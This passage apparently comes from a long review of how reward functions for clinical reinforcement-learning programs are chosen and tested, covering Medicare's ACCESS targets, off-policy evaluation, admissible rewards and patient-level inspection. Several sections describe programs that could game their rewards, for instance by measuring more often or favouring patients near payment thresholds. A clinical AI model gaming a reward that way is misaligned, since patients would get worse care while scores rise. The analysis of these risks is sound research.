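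The first milestone also requires only one good reading, so the program can earn points by measuring more often. Suppose a patient's average pressure has fallen by 10 mmHg, and single readings vary around that average with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg. Ignoring error in the starting value, one reading has a 27% chance of showing a fall of at least 15 mmHg. The chance that at least one reading shows such a fall rises to 71% with four independent readings and 98% with twelve. Singh and colleagues want the program to order extra measurements when these would help it decide on treatment, but here the extra measurements would earn points even if the treatment never changed. The milestone also seems generous, since 96% of patients with high blood pressure reached it under ordinary care in their simulation, although the average reduction was only 13.8 mmHg. Averaging several readings would remove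 most of this problem.

The panel rule creates the largest difference. A program that maximised an organisation's ACCESS payment would concentrate on the patients closest to their targets. Lowering the blood pressure of someone who was certain to miss the weight target would not raise the payment, and neither would helping more patients meet their targets once half the panel had succeeded. Altitude's reward gives points for each patient and each condition, so it still rewards treating all of them.

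That is better for patients, but Singh and colleagues chose it themselves, so they have to defend both the choice and what it leaves out. The reward has no term for hypoglycaemia, fainting or kidney injury, any of which can result from lowering blood sugar or blood pressure too aggressively. Their design sends high-risk decisions to a clinician for review, which may prevent some of this harm, but the program still learns from a reward that adds points for lower readings and subtracts none for the harm.

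### The simulation

Singh and colleagues tested their reward on simulated populations of 2,000 patients each. Each week the program chose one of three medication levels and whether to contact the patient. It learned from the records of three types of simulated clinician. Half of the patients had clinicians who were slow to intensify treatment. In some versions the program gave more weight to clinicians with higher capability scores, which the researchers calculated from patients' results.

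The researchers compared the milestone reward with a terminal reward of +2.5 if the patient's condition was under control at the end and −2.5 if the outcome was poor. They derive roughly equal milestone weights from ACCESS, but the milestones in the simulation were worth 1, 1.5 and 2.5 points. The simulation therefore didn't test the version whose validity is supposed to come from CMS.

| Source of treatment decisions | Diabetes: first milestone | Diabetes: control | High blood pressure: control |
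|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated clinicians | 91% | 27% | 14% |
| Milestone reward, all clinicians weighted equally | 72% | 16% | 14% |
| Milestone reward, capability weighting | 74% | 17% | 12% |
| Terminal reward, capability weighting | 92% | 42% | 18% |

With capability weighting, the program brought 17% of diabetes patients under control when trained on the milestone reward and 42% when trained on the terminal reward. With the milestone reward, it also did worse than the clinicians whose records it had learned from.

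In Singh and colleagues' study, replacing the milestone reward with the terminal one, while keeping capability weighting, raised the rate of diabetes control by 25 percentage points. With the milestone reward, capability weighting changed that rate by only one or two points. These results suggest that the choice of reward matters more than capability weighting, although Singh and colleagues conclude the opposite. They report no results for the terminal reward without capability weighting, so it's impossible to say how much the weighting contributed to the 42%.

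They attribute the poor result to the milestone reward giving too much credit for partial responses, so that reaching full control adds less reward. They also say that the program's description of patients was too coarse and that a more detailed one might show the reward's advantage.

Discounting gives this explanation some support. The program used a discount factor of 0.97 per week, so at the start of treatment, the 1 point for a first milestone in week 8 is worth 0.78, while the 2.5 points for control in week 40 are worth 0.74. An early partial response therefore counts slightly more than later control, even though control has the larger weight.

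Too much credit for partial responses doesn't seem to be the whole problem, because the program was also worse at producing them. It brought only 74% of diabetes patients to the first milestone, compared with 92% under the terminal reward. Intensifying treatment also carried little penalty, since the simulated drugs had no side effects and changing a patient's medication subtracted only 0.01 points. A program that had fully learned the milestone reward would presumably have kept intensifying treatment until patients were under control. The failure looks more like poor learning, even though the milestones were supposed to make learning easier.

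Potential-based shaping would have been a safer way to use the first two milestones, because only control would then count towards the goal. As designed, a partial response counts too, so Singh and colleagues would need evidence that its value to patients justifies its points. They say that the reward's value comes mainly from its alignment with ACCESS, so the case for the reward depends heavily on how much weight Medicare's backing deserves.

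### What Medicare's backing is worth

CMS describes ACCESS as a test. CMS may randomly assign some people who try to enrol to a control group, and it will evaluate the effect on quality of care and spending before anyone decides whether to make ACCESS permanent. ACCESS had not yet started when Singh and colleagues called it a "payer-validated reward structure in production". For patients with blood-pressure or diabetes targets who joined on the first day, organisations can't submit final measurements until April 2027.

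CMS is also still checking some of its own thresholds. At the end of the year, it asks every patient in the pain and mental-health tracks how much better or worse they feel than when treatment began. It will compare their answers with changes in their questionnaire scores to see whether the improvement targets are set at the right level. It doesn't ask this question in the blood-pressure and diabetes tracks, which are the ones Altitude uses.

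CMS designed some features of the rules for paying organisations, not for describing good care. It chose the 50% threshold partly so that organisations could succeed even if some patients dropped out. It measures improvement from each patient's starting point so that organisations have less reason to avoid the sickest people. These features are sensible for payment, but a reward function has to rank treatments for a patient.

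Medicare has backed a poor measure before. In the mid-2000s, hospitals had to report how often pneumonia patients got their first antibiotic within four hours of arrival, or lose part of their annual payment increase. *Timing of Antibiotic Administration and Outcomes for Medicare Patients Hospitalized With Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Houck, Bratzler and colleagues, 2004) supported the rule. Among 13,771 patients who had taken no antibiotics before arriving, 11.6% of those treated within four hours died within 30 days, compared with 12.7% of those treated later. But this association in past records may not be causal, because patients whose pneumonia is hard to recognise may both wait longer for treatment and have a worse outlook.

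Doctors often can't confirm pneumonia within four hours. The measure counted only patients whose final diagnosis was pneumonia, so giving antibiotics to people who turned out to have something else didn't lower a hospital's score. *Misdiagnosis of Community-Acquired Pneumonia and Inappropriate Utilization of Antibiotics* (Kanwar, Brar and colleagues, 2007) compared patients admitted with suspected pneumonia in 2003, before the four-hour rule, and in 2005, after it. The share who got antibiotics within four hours rose from 53.8% to 65.8%, while the share whose final diagnosis was pneumonia fell from 75.9% to 58.9%.

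The harm may not have been widespread. *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (Friedberg, Mehrotra and Linder, 2009) found no increase in pneumonia diagnoses or antibiotic use in national data on emergency visits after public reporting began. Medicare still relaxed the limit to six hours and later dropped the measure. A program rewarded only for meeting the four-hour rule would have had a stronger incentive than any doctor to treat everyone with a cough.

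ACCESS is less exposed to this problem because most of its targets are for health measurements, whereas the antibiotic rule measured what staff did. But payers also care about spending, which can be a misleading measure of health. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed this for the kind of model that Jacobs and Wallach criticise for measuring need by cost.

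The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. At the score where patients automatically qualified for extra support, Black patients therefore had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers estimated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. An evaluation that checked only how well the algorithm predicted costs would have missed this disparity.

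One ACCESS rule has a similar weakness. To avoid paying twice for the same care, CMS can cut an organisation's payment by up to 25% if more than 10% of its patients get certain services elsewhere, such as nutrition therapy or an initial session of diabetes training. But a patient who can't reach any other provider counts in the organisation's favour, just as the cost algorithm rated patients with poor access to care as healthy. Altitude's reward rightly leaves this rule out, but "aligned with ACCESS" then refers only to the parts that Singh and colleagues selected.

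Their design could disadvantage patients with poor access in another way. It removes an action from the program's options if the chance of completing it is too low, for example below 5%. The program could therefore rule out a specialist referral for a patient who has no transport, even though arranging transport might be better. The researchers recognise that social circumstances affect these estimates, and say each organisation must decide whether to correct for past differences in how clinicians treated such patients.

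### The case for borrowing from a payer

Medicare's definitions still have advantages over a reward that one research team has written for itself. Like FDA's definition of HbA1c, they are public and fixed in advance, so it would be easy to catch a developer who changed 130 mmHg to 135 to improve the results. By contrast, readers of the Medicaid study can't see the weights in its reward.

CMS also checks the data. Organisations can't use blood-pressure readings that patients report themselves, and lab results have to meet set standards. CMS designed some rules to prevent specific kinds of gaming. An organisation can enrol someone who says they have high blood pressure and start treatment before confirming the diagnosis. If later readings show that an untreated patient doesn't have the condition, the organisation can keep up to two months of payments if it submits those readings. Otherwise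 it has to return all the payments, and an organisation with many such cases may face an audit.

Other safeguards apply to the choice of patients and treatments. Participants must treat every qualifying condition that a patient has within a track, so they can't legitimately manage only the easy ones. CMS also plans to publish each organisation's risk-adjusted results, which account for how sick its patients were. If the adjustment is good enough, this could expose an organisation that met its targets by choosing healthier people. CMS had not explained its adjustment method when Mondaq's *Application Window Opens Soon For CMS ACCESS Model Expanding Technology-Supported Care Options* described the model before applications opened in January 2026.

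These protections, including audits and public reporting, don't affect a program trained only on the targets unless its designers turn them into limits on what it can do. The same problem arises when a designer copies HbA1c from FDA's guidance but leaves out FDA's weighing of risks.

The strongest practical argument for using Medicare's targets is that they already affect care. About 160 organisations take part in ACCESS, and health plans covering 165 million people have pledged to adopt similar payments. These organisations have a financial reason to pursue the targets whether or not they use reinforcement learning. If a program's reward omits the targets, managers may overrule its recommendations or refuse to buy it. Including the payment in the reward at least makes the incentive visible, so researchers can study its effects.

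This is a good reason to include the payment in an evaluation, but a weak one for making it the program's goal. Doctors working under ACCESS can still treat the fifty-first patient properly because they have professional duties and can see who needs help, whereas a program has only its reward to guide it. Developers could train the program on outcomes they can justify for each patient and separately report how many patients would meet Medicare's targets. If the resulting policy produced 45 successes among 100 patients, compared with 50 under a payment-driven policy, the organisation would lose $1,440 a year and could decide whether the better care was worth that amount.

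## Testing a reward against patient records and in trials

The basic way to test a reward is to judge the policy trained on it by an outcome it wasn't trained on, as developers could do with Medicare's targets. Most studies instead use off-policy evaluation to estimate how many points the policy would earn from the same reward that trained it. A high score shows only that the policy learned to earn those points, not that they represent good care.

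Suppose two teams each train a policy for taking patients off ventilators. Both give +100 for survival and −100 for death, but one deducts 1 point per ventilator day and the other deducts 0.5.

| | Survival | Ventilator days | Score at −1 per day | Score at −0.5 per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 4 | 56 | 58 |
| Policy B | 82% | 9 | 55 | 59.5 |

Policy A scores higher at 1 point per day and policy B scores higher at 0.5, so each team can report that its own policy is better. Neither team has made an estimation error, and records from a million more patients would not resolve their disagreement.

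Researchers could compare the policies on an outcome outside the reward, such as whether patients were living at home six months later. They can use the weights from importance sampling to average any outcome in the records. If 60% of patients were living at home under policy A and 55% under policy B, that would support the first team's reward in a way that neither team's points could. The outcome shouldn't depend directly on the treatment, as the support-free days in Tan and colleagues' evaluation did.

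### Correlation with patient outcomes

A simple test asks whether the patients who earned more reward in the records also did better. *medR* uses a version of it to choose between rewards that a language model has written. The model first picks seven measurements from a statistical summary of the records, and clinicians check its choices. It then writes 20 candidate rewards as computer code, all with the same structure:

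reward = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) − λ × (cost of treatment)

Φ is higher when the patient's measurements are recent and close to normal, and it shrinks as the stay goes on. The penalty rises with the dose.

Three scores then rank the candidates. Each is a correlation, across recorded stays, between the total reward and something else:

- The *survival* score uses a reference score for how well the patient did.
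- The *confidence* score uses the average age of the measurements, with the sign reversed, so rewards that rely on old readings do worse.
- The *competence* score uses the improvement in the patient's measurements, minus a penalty for the dose.

The researchers drop any candidate that another one beats overall, then choose the remaining candidate closest to the best value on all three scores. But the instructions to the language model also ask for a reward with survival, confidence and competence parts, so a candidate that follows them will tend to score well.

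The researchers also chose the reference score, which is

G = (1 if the patient survived, otherwise 0) + (share of hours with SOFA less than 2 points from its admission value)

As printed, this formula gives no credit for a large improvement. Suppose three patients are admitted with a SOFA of 10 and followed for 72 hours. A survivor who stays at 10 throughout scores 2. A survivor whose SOFA drops to 4 after six hours scores 1.08, because only the first six hours count. A patient who stays at 10 and then dies scores 1, only 0.08 less than the survivor who improved.

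The article describes this part of the score as an increase in SOFA over admission, so the researchers may have meant to penalize only patients who got worse. That version would be better, but it would still score a recovering patient the same as a stable one.

A correlation with survival can also arise simply because sicker patients get more treatment. The article's appendix contains a sample reward for sepsis that shows how. Its Φ lies between 0 and 1 and halves every 48 hours. Over a 72-hour stay with γ = 0.99, the Φ terms add up to

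0.17 × (health score at the end) − (health score at the start)

Treatment can't change the starting score, so improving the patient's condition can add at most 0.17 points. The lowest dose of one drug subtracts 0.0625 points an hour. Three hours of it at the start of the stay therefore subtract more than a complete recovery adds, and a program that fully maximised this reward would give very little of either drug.

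Giving the highest dose of one drug for all 72 hours reduces the total reward by about 12.9 points after discounting. A patient's total reward under this function therefore mainly measures how little treatment they received. Since doctors give less treatment to patients who are less sick, that total will tend to correlate with survival even if withholding the drugs does harm. The AI Clinician's evaluation had the same problem when it favoured giving no drugs to anyone.

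The researchers sensibly kept mortality out of their rewards, which makes it a fairer outside check, and reserved separate patients for testing the rewards. They also scored every trained policy on one further reward, written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, instead of scoring each one on its own reward. That puts the policies on a common scale, but nobody has shown that scores on this scale track good care.

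On that scale, the *medR* policy for 7,501 sepsis patients scored −12.4 and the clinicians −54.5, which the researchers report as a 77.3% improvement. The percentage has no clinical meaning, because adding 100 points to every stay would change it to 93% without changing any treatment. A policy trained on SOFA alone scored −13.1, and its confidence interval overlaps that of the *medR* policy. For dialysis, with 857 patients, the *medR* policy scored −34.7 and one trained only on survival scored −35.0.

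### Changing the weights and the comparison

Researchers can also vary the reward and see whether their conclusions hold. In the ventilator example, policies A and B tie when the reward subtracts 0.8 points for each ventilator day, which is equivalent to 0.4 percentage points of survival. Reporting this threshold is more useful than reporting that the result was "sensitive to the weights". A doctor should prefer policy A if they think avoiding a day on the ventilator is worth more than 0.4 percentage points of survival, and policy B if they think it is worth less.

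When researchers have thousands of policies to test, they usually count how many keep their advantage under different weightings of the reward. More than half of the promising policies in Roggeveen and colleagues' ventilation study did. But all six weightings combined the same kinds of intermediate and terminal reward, so a policy that neglected patients' quality of life after discharge could have done well under all of them.

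Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. They found that the apparent performance of learned policies changed considerably with the evaluation method and with how researchers defined the problem. With some combinations of evaluation method and reward, choosing treatments at random beat the trained policies.

If a random policy, which ignores the patient's condition, scores higher than the trained policy, either the trained policy is very bad or the evaluation isn't measuring the quality of treatment. Researchers need to find out which before they report anything else. Luo and colleagues complain that many studies leave out such simple comparisons, although they take little extra work.

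Comparisons with crude rules can also expose a bad outcome definition. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) describes a program that decides when simulated cancer patients should pause treatment. Under the program, their cancer took 50.4 months on average to progress, compared with 29.6 months under AT50, an existing rule that pauses treatment once the tumour marker PSA has halved, and 15.8 months under continuous treatment.

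The researchers then tried a definition from earlier work, which counts progression only if the tumour grows during treatment, so growth during a break carries no penalty. Under this definition, a crude rule that withheld treatment whenever allowed reached 53.8 months, the same as the trained policies, while AT50 reached 52.6. The program's lead over AT50 shrank from 21 months to about one. The researchers concluded that such a definition can't be used to test whether adapting treatment to PSA helps. Without the crude rule for comparison, they might have reported 53.8 months as their best result.

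### Rewards that the records can test

Some rewards produce policies that nobody can evaluate from past records. If a reward penalises only time on the ventilator, the program may take patients off much earlier than doctors did, and few, if any, records will show what happens to patients taken off that early. Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, proposed a way to screen out such rewards. They tried it on 6,883 intensive-care admissions, with a reward that penalised more than 48 hours on the ventilator, reinsertion of the tube, and abnormal readings once the patient was off the machine.

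The method has these steps:

1. The designer proposes a weight for each term. The weights' absolute values add up to 1, so only their relative sizes matter.
2. The program learns a policy from the weighted reward.
3. Importance sampling estimates the total of each term under that policy. Multiplying the totals by their weights gives the policy's value, V.
4. The reward is *consistent* if V is close enough to the value of the clinicians' care, C.
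5. The reward is *evaluable* if the estimate of V is precise enough.
6. A reward that passes both checks is *admissible*. If it fails either one, the method searches for the nearest weights that pass.

For positive values, the conditions in steps 4 and 5 are

C/(1 + ε) ≤ V ≤ C/(1 − ε)

lower confidence bound of V ≥ (1 − Δ) × V

The designer chooses ε and Δ. In the ventilator experiment both were 0.9, which is very lenient. If the clinicians' care has a value of 10, a policy passes the first check with any value from 5.3 to 100. An estimate of 10 passes the second check if its lower bound is at least 1. If the reward consists only of penalties, all the values are negative and the limits in the first check have to swap places.

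The first check compares total reward, so a policy can pass if it earns a total similar to the doctors', even if it treats patients quite differently. The 2019 paper describes this check as keeping policies close to past behaviour. The later conference version, *Defining admissible rewards for high-confidence policy evaluation in batch reinforcement learning*, more accurately describes it as a limit on how far the policies' performance deviates.

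To see whether the method helped, Prasad and colleagues calculated the *effective sample size*, which shows how many patients an estimate really depends on. If ρ is the weight that importance sampling gives to each patient, it equals

(sum of ρ)² / (sum of ρ²)

The result is 100 when 100 patients have equal weight, and close to 1 when one of them has nearly all the weight. The table gives the results for four proposed rewards. The adjusted weights are for ventilator time, reinsertion and abnormal readings, in that order.

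| Proposed reward | Effective sample size | Adjusted weights | New effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator time only | 2.0 | 0.82, 0.13, 0.05 | 13.3 |
| Reinsertion only | 24.6 | −0.07, 0.82, 0.08 | 32.7 |
| Abnormal readings only | 113.1 | 0.25, −0.06, 0.68 | 119.1 |
| All three equally | 79.9 | 0.16, 0.43, 0.40 | 95.6 |

The researchers set aside 3,883 admissions for testing, but the evaluation of the policy that minimised ventilator time depended on the equivalent of two patients. Adjusting the weights raised this to 13, still far too few to support a claim about patient safety.

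The adjustment can also produce weights that make no clinical sense. Each term is already a penalty, so a negative weight turns it into a bonus. In the third row, the adjusted reward gives a small bonus when a patient needs the tube reinserted. The statistical checks didn't prevent this, but a clinician reading the weights would spot it at once.

An admissible reward is testable and roughly compatible with current practice, but it isn't necessarily right. Prasad and colleagues say that clinicians tend to underestimate when patients are ready to come off the ventilator, which keeps them in intensive care for longer. The rewards that passed mostly favoured the same caution, which the researchers suggest may reveal a bias in the clinicians' behaviour. The method therefore tends to select rewards that favour a habit its designers consider a fault. The study included only patients who were successfully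 discharged, so its records can't show whether the reward's weights protect patients from dying.

The method worked better in an HIV simulation, where the researchers knew the true reward. They started with weights of −0.33 for the amount of virus and 0.33 for immune cells. The method moved these to −0.11 and 0.57, close to the true values of −0.1 and 0.5. But the simulated expert pursued the true reward with occasional mistakes, whereas real clinicians may have consistent biases.

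### Checking individual patients

Average scores can hide absurd treatment of particular patients. Ji and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician from 20,090 intensive-care admissions and examined it with a method called trajectory inspection. To find the cases most likely to reveal a fault, they searched for conditions in which the program recommended much more aggressive treatment than doctors gave, and for patients whose predicted results were far better than their real ones. They then read the full clinical notes for two patients and compared what had happened to each with five simulated courses.

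One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Doctors usually gave patients in her condition about 30 millilitres of fluid over four hours, just enough to keep the drip open, and no vasopressor. The program recommended 848 millilitres and a vasopressor, which could have caused fluid to build up in her lungs.

The recommendation was based on very little evidence. Only six patients in that condition had received the aggressive treatment, and all six survived. Of the 161 who received the usual treatment, 148 survived, or 92%. If the two treatments were equally effective, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time. The program doesn't adjust for small samples, so it rated the aggressive treatment as better.

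The other patient had advanced lung cancer. He, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment, and he died soon after switching to comfort care. The program recommended limited fluids and vasopressors and predicted in all five simulations that he would be alive after 90 days. No dose of either could have treated the tumour. The reward was also wrong for him, at least once the goal of his care changed to comfort, because it still gave −100 for his death.

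Both cases fit a wider pattern in the dataset. Ji and colleagues looked at the 100 conditions in which clinicians chose the program's recommended treatment least often. In 99 of them, doctors' most common choice included no vasopressor, but in 87 the program recommended one, often at a high dose. These conditions made up about a quarter of the training data.

They also found that the program had added the reward at the wrong time. The records stop after 20 four-hour steps, even if the patient is still in intensive care. In those cases, the program added the +100 or −100 for 90-day survival at the cut-off, as though the patient had just left. It therefore learned that a stay could end suddenly at almost any point. In the training records, 4.9% of the survivors whose stays ended in discharge were still on a vasopressor in the last step, compared with 52.8% in the simulated stays that ended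 this way.

Reading the reward function alone would not have revealed this error, because ±100 for survival looks the same wherever the program attaches it. Trajectory inspection also has limits. It requires a model that can simulate patients, and it targets cases where the program differs from doctors or predicts a surprising recovery. If a flawed reward leads to the same treatment that doctors already give, the inspection is unlikely to reveal the flaw.

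### New hospitals

OVISS, the vasopressin study, tested its rule on more patients than most studies did. Kalimouttou and colleagues developed the rule with records from five Californian hospitals, then evaluated it on another 628 patients from the same source and 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals across the United States. They measured its advantage over clinicians using the reward it was trained to maximize, so this comparison is circular too.

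Their analysis of hospital deaths is more informative. They compared patients whose doctors had started vasopressin at about the time the rule recommended with patients whose doctors had not. This outcome is only partly independent of the reward, which already penalised deaths in hospital. But the reward's other terms could have led the program to a rule that lowered norepinephrine doses and increased deaths. Patients whose treatment matched the rule had lower odds of death, which is some evidence that this didn't happen.

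The size of the association is harder to believe. If 35% of patients die under ordinary care, an odds ratio of 0.81 implies a death rate of about 30%. The pooled trials of vasopressin-type drugs, with a relative risk of 0.95, imply about 33%. The comparison isn't exact because those trials tested the drugs rather than this timing rule. Still, the rule gives vasopressin to 87% of patients, which is close to giving it to everyone. The difference might be due to better timing or to unrecorded reasons for the doctors' decisions.

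The loss of statistical significance under equal weights is a good reason to doubt those weights. But if researchers use data on deaths to choose between weightings, they need to test their choice on new patients.

Moving a policy to a different part of the hospital is a harder test. Nauka and colleagues (2025) considered this for sepsis in *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*. A policy built for intensive care may make a decision every four hours, which leaves only one or two decisions during a typical emergency visit. Doctors may not yet have the laboratory results needed for a SOFA score, so a reward based on changes in SOFA could be unavailable when it is needed.

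Zhao points out that a policy can also fail after a promising start. Once it changes how patients are treated, it encounters conditions that were rare in the records, where its predictions may be unreliable. More of a policy remains untested the further it departs from past practice.

A transfer study doesn't by itself independently test the reward. Survival is both a common reward for sepsis policies and the usual way to judge them, so measuring survival in a new setting tests whether the policy still achieves its original goal. To test whether the goal is a good one, researchers would have to add an outcome that the reward left out, such as disability among survivors. A poor result in the new setting could also mean that the reward is sound but the model of patients is wrong for that setting.

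### Trials in patients

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that adjusts insulin doses for hospital patients. The program learned from a reward based on patients' glucose levels. After simulations and a blinded review by doctors, the researchers used it to treat 16 patients. Their average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre (about 200 to 155 mg/dL), and none had severe low blood sugar.

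The trial's main outcome and the reward were both based on the patients' glucose, so the outcome was not an independent check on the reward. The trial showed that the program could lower glucose in real people, which no study of records can show, but not that the reward weighted high and low readings correctly. It also had no comparison group, and glucose often improves in hospital anyway, as patients get regular meals and treatment for whatever brought them in. None of the 16 patients had a severe low, but with so few patients, the true rate could still be as high as 17%.

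A later randomised trial, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (2025), compared an AI dosing system with doctors' own dosing in hospital patients. Its main outcome was time in range, another measure of glucose, so it also provides little evidence on whether patients were better off in other ways. Oralytics has the same limitation as long as its main measure is brushing.

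Using the same outcome for the reward and the trial is less of a problem if other evidence links that outcome to patients' health. Such evidence links HbA1c to damage to small blood vessels, but there is none for a few days of lower glucose in hospital. A larger insulin trial could count infections, readmissions and episodes of low glucose that need emergency treatment, provided the reward doesn't already include them.

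Even with an independent outcome, a trial that compares a program with ordinary care tests every part of the program at once. Patients may do better because of the reward or because of the closer monitoring that came with the program. To isolate the reward's effect, researchers could train two policies with the same data and learning method but different rewards, then randomly assign patients to one or the other. They would need to choose, before the trial, a main outcome that supporters of both rewards accept.

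Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose mortality is 35% with one reward and 33% with the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 8,800 patients in each group. They could enroll fewer if they chose a more sensitive outcome, such as a score for how well patients manage daily life, or included only patients for whom the two policies disagree. If the policies hardly ever disagree, the choice between the rewards matters little in practice.

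### Documenting the evidence

Articles often make it hard to tell which of these tests a reward has passed. Zhao proposes an *evidence ladder* with six rungs, each depending on the ones below it.

| Rung | Question | What it involves for a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem make clinical sense? | Saying who chose the outcomes and why |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Checking for rare treatments and missing causes |
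| Estimation | Does the policy seem to improve outcomes? | Using several estimators and simple comparison policies |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Varying the weights, outcomes and patient groups |
| Prospective study | Does it help in real care? | Running silent trials, then controlled ones |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Monitoring outcomes and reviewing the reward |

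In a *silent trial*, the program makes recommendations for current patients but nobody acts on them. Such a trial can reveal missing data or strange advice without exposing anyone to harm.

Zhao also proposes that each study include an *evidence card*. Researchers would list every component of the reward with its scale and timing, say who chose them, and report at least one test with different weights or time horizons. They would also explain how any surrogate relates to patient benefit, describe the policies they rejected, and name the highest rung they had reached. The Medicaid study would have to publish its weights to complete the card. OVISS could report its equal-weights result as a test of the reward rather than as a side analysis.

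The ladder helps show how far a system has come, but it can make a weak reward look well supported. The insulin trial with 16 patients reached the fifth rung even though its main outcome came from the same glucose measurements as its reward. It would help to add a line to the card stating the study's main outcome and whether the reward already contains it.

An evidence card can also go out of date. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that developers keep updating after a system is in use, recording what the system optimises, why they chose that goal, and what happened when they changed it. The paper's worked examples include a chatbot, film recommendations and traffic control, but the idea suits medicine, where targets change and some systems revise their own rewards. The program that Singh and colleagues want to train on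 clinicians' overrides would revise its reward continually.

Suppose a hospital halves the penalty for a ventilator day from 1 point to 0.5, with survival and death still at ±100. In its Reward Report, the hospital would record the date of the change, the reason for it, and its effect on the trade-off: a ventilator day now counts as much as 0.25 percentage points of survival, down from 0.5. It would also list the patients whose recommended treatment changed. An outside reviewer could then check whether the hospital made the change before or after it saw the results.

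## Choosing between the methods, and who should choose

A hospital can document its reward function thoroughly and still have chosen a poor one. Different methods for justifying a reward can also lead to different treatment choices, even when nobody disputes the results, as an invented example shows.

### Four invented patients

Four people with diabetes start at different HbA1c levels. Policy G treats them gently, and policy I treats them intensively. Nobody dies under either policy, but one person has an episode of severe hypoglycaemia under policy I.

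| | HbA1c at start | End, policy G | End, policy I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 7.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| Patient 2 | 8.2% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| Patient 3 | 9.4% | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Patient 4 | 10.0% | 9.2% | 8.0% |
| Severe episodes | | 0 | 1 |

A reward for survival alone can't distinguish between the policies. A reward for the total fall in HbA1c favours policy I by 4.4 points to 2.8, just as it would have favoured intensive treatment in ACCORD. The diabetes reward that Zheng and colleagues used gives more credit for falls from high levels, so it favours policy I by 10.9 to 6.2 if each patient's whole change counts as one step. Neither of the last two rewards subtracts anything for the episode.

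More patients meet the ACCESS target for HbA1c (below 7.5%, or a fall of at least one point) under policy G than under policy I, three compared with two. Both policies reach Medicare's 50% threshold, so on HbA1c alone the organisation would receive the same payment for either. The milestone reward that Singh and colleagues present as aligned with ACCESS would rank policy I higher. No patient reaches its 7.0% threshold for control, but two patients reach its first milestone, a one-point fall, under policy I and one does under policy G.

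Expert elicitation would ask people how many points of HbA1c avoiding one episode is worth. If they say c, policy I scores 4.4 − c and policy G scores 2.8, so policy I is better only if c is below 1.6.

A clinician who picks policy G reveals only that, under this model, c is above 1.6. It could be 1.7 or 50. The choices of many clinicians would narrow this down, but only with an assumption about how consistently clinicians choose the better option, measured by β. If 80% pick policy G, the usual formula gives a c of about 3.0 when β is 1 and about 2.3 when β is 2.

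Clinicians may also pick policy G because of how they are paid. Singh and colleagues consider contracts like ACCESS a good setting for learning from clinicians' overrides, because the payment rewards early, effective treatment and is tied to a clear outcome for each patient. But a clinician under such a contract might prefer policy G because it clears the 50% threshold by a safer margin. Researchers could then mistake a response to the payer's target for a clinical judgement about hypoglycaemia.

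All these comparisons assume that every patient gets the same policy. Patients 1 and 2 do better under policy G, regardless of the weight given to an episode, while patients 3 and 4 have a larger fall in HbA1c under policy I. If each pair gets the policy that lowers their HbA1c more, the total fall is 4.8 points and all four patients meet the ACCESS target.

Whether patients 3 and 4 should accept intensive treatment depends on their risk of an episode and how much they mind one. Suppose each has a 50% risk under policy I and none under policy G. Patient 3 gains 0.8 points from policy I, so policy I is worthwhile if they count an episode as a loss of less than 1.6 points. Patient 4 gains 1.2 points, so the limit is 2.4. If both count an episode as a loss of 2 points, patient 4 should choose intensive treatment and patient 3 should not.

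Zhao recommends reporting outcomes separately when people dispute how to combine them. Here that would mean reporting a fall of 2.8 points with no episodes and a fall of 4.4 points with one episode, preferably for each patient as well as in total.

### Trade-offs between the methods

The methods also differ in what they require from developers and how they can fail. The ratings in this table are judgements based on the studies of each method.

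| Source of the reward | Independence from the designer | Fit to individual values | Frequency of signal | Openness to gaming | Cost | Transfer to other settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own choice | None | Low: one set of weights for everyone | Whatever the designer chooses | High: often no outside check | Very low | Easy to copy, but the reasons may not apply |
| Intermediate signs of recovery | Low | Low | High: often hourly | High, unless the points cancel out | Low | Needs the same tests at the same intervals |
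| Asking clinicians and patients | Medium: designers choose the questions | High, if each patient's own answers count | Depends on the outcomes they weigh | Medium: people can exaggerate | High | Uncertain: other populations may answer differently |
| Clinicians' past decisions | Medium: designers choose the model | Low: mostly reflects clinicians' habits | High: every decision | Medium: shared mistakes look like goals | Medium: needs detailed records | Poor where staffing or customs differ |
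| Regulators' outcomes | High for definitions, none for weights | Low | From minutes for glucose to months for HbA1c | Medium: other treatments can shift the measure | Low | Good for similar drugs and patients |
| Payers' outcomes | High for targets, low for anything added | Low | Low: payment depends on a yearly result | High near cut-offs, though audits help | Low | Limited by the payer's rules and patients |

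Outcomes that a designer can't alter are also hard to adapt to individual patients. CMS calls its targets personalised because they depend on each patient's starting measurements, but they don't depend on what the patient wants. CMS also says that the minimum improvement isn't meant to be a patient's ultimate goal, but it would become the goal of a program rewarded for reaching it.

Wide adoption can make a reward seem more transferable than it is. CMS (2025) suggests that ACCESS could extend to commercial health plans because it uses standard billing systems. Those plans mostly cover younger people, who have more years ahead in which diabetes could damage their eyes and kidneys. These patients might reasonably want an HbA1c lower than 7.5%, and sharing a billing system doesn't show whether 7.5% is right for them.

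Designers can combine methods. In the invented example, they could take the rules for measuring HbA1c from the FDA and the value of c from patients. They would still have to decide which patients to ask, and whether one person's answer should affect another person's treatment.

### Patients' values and fixed rankings

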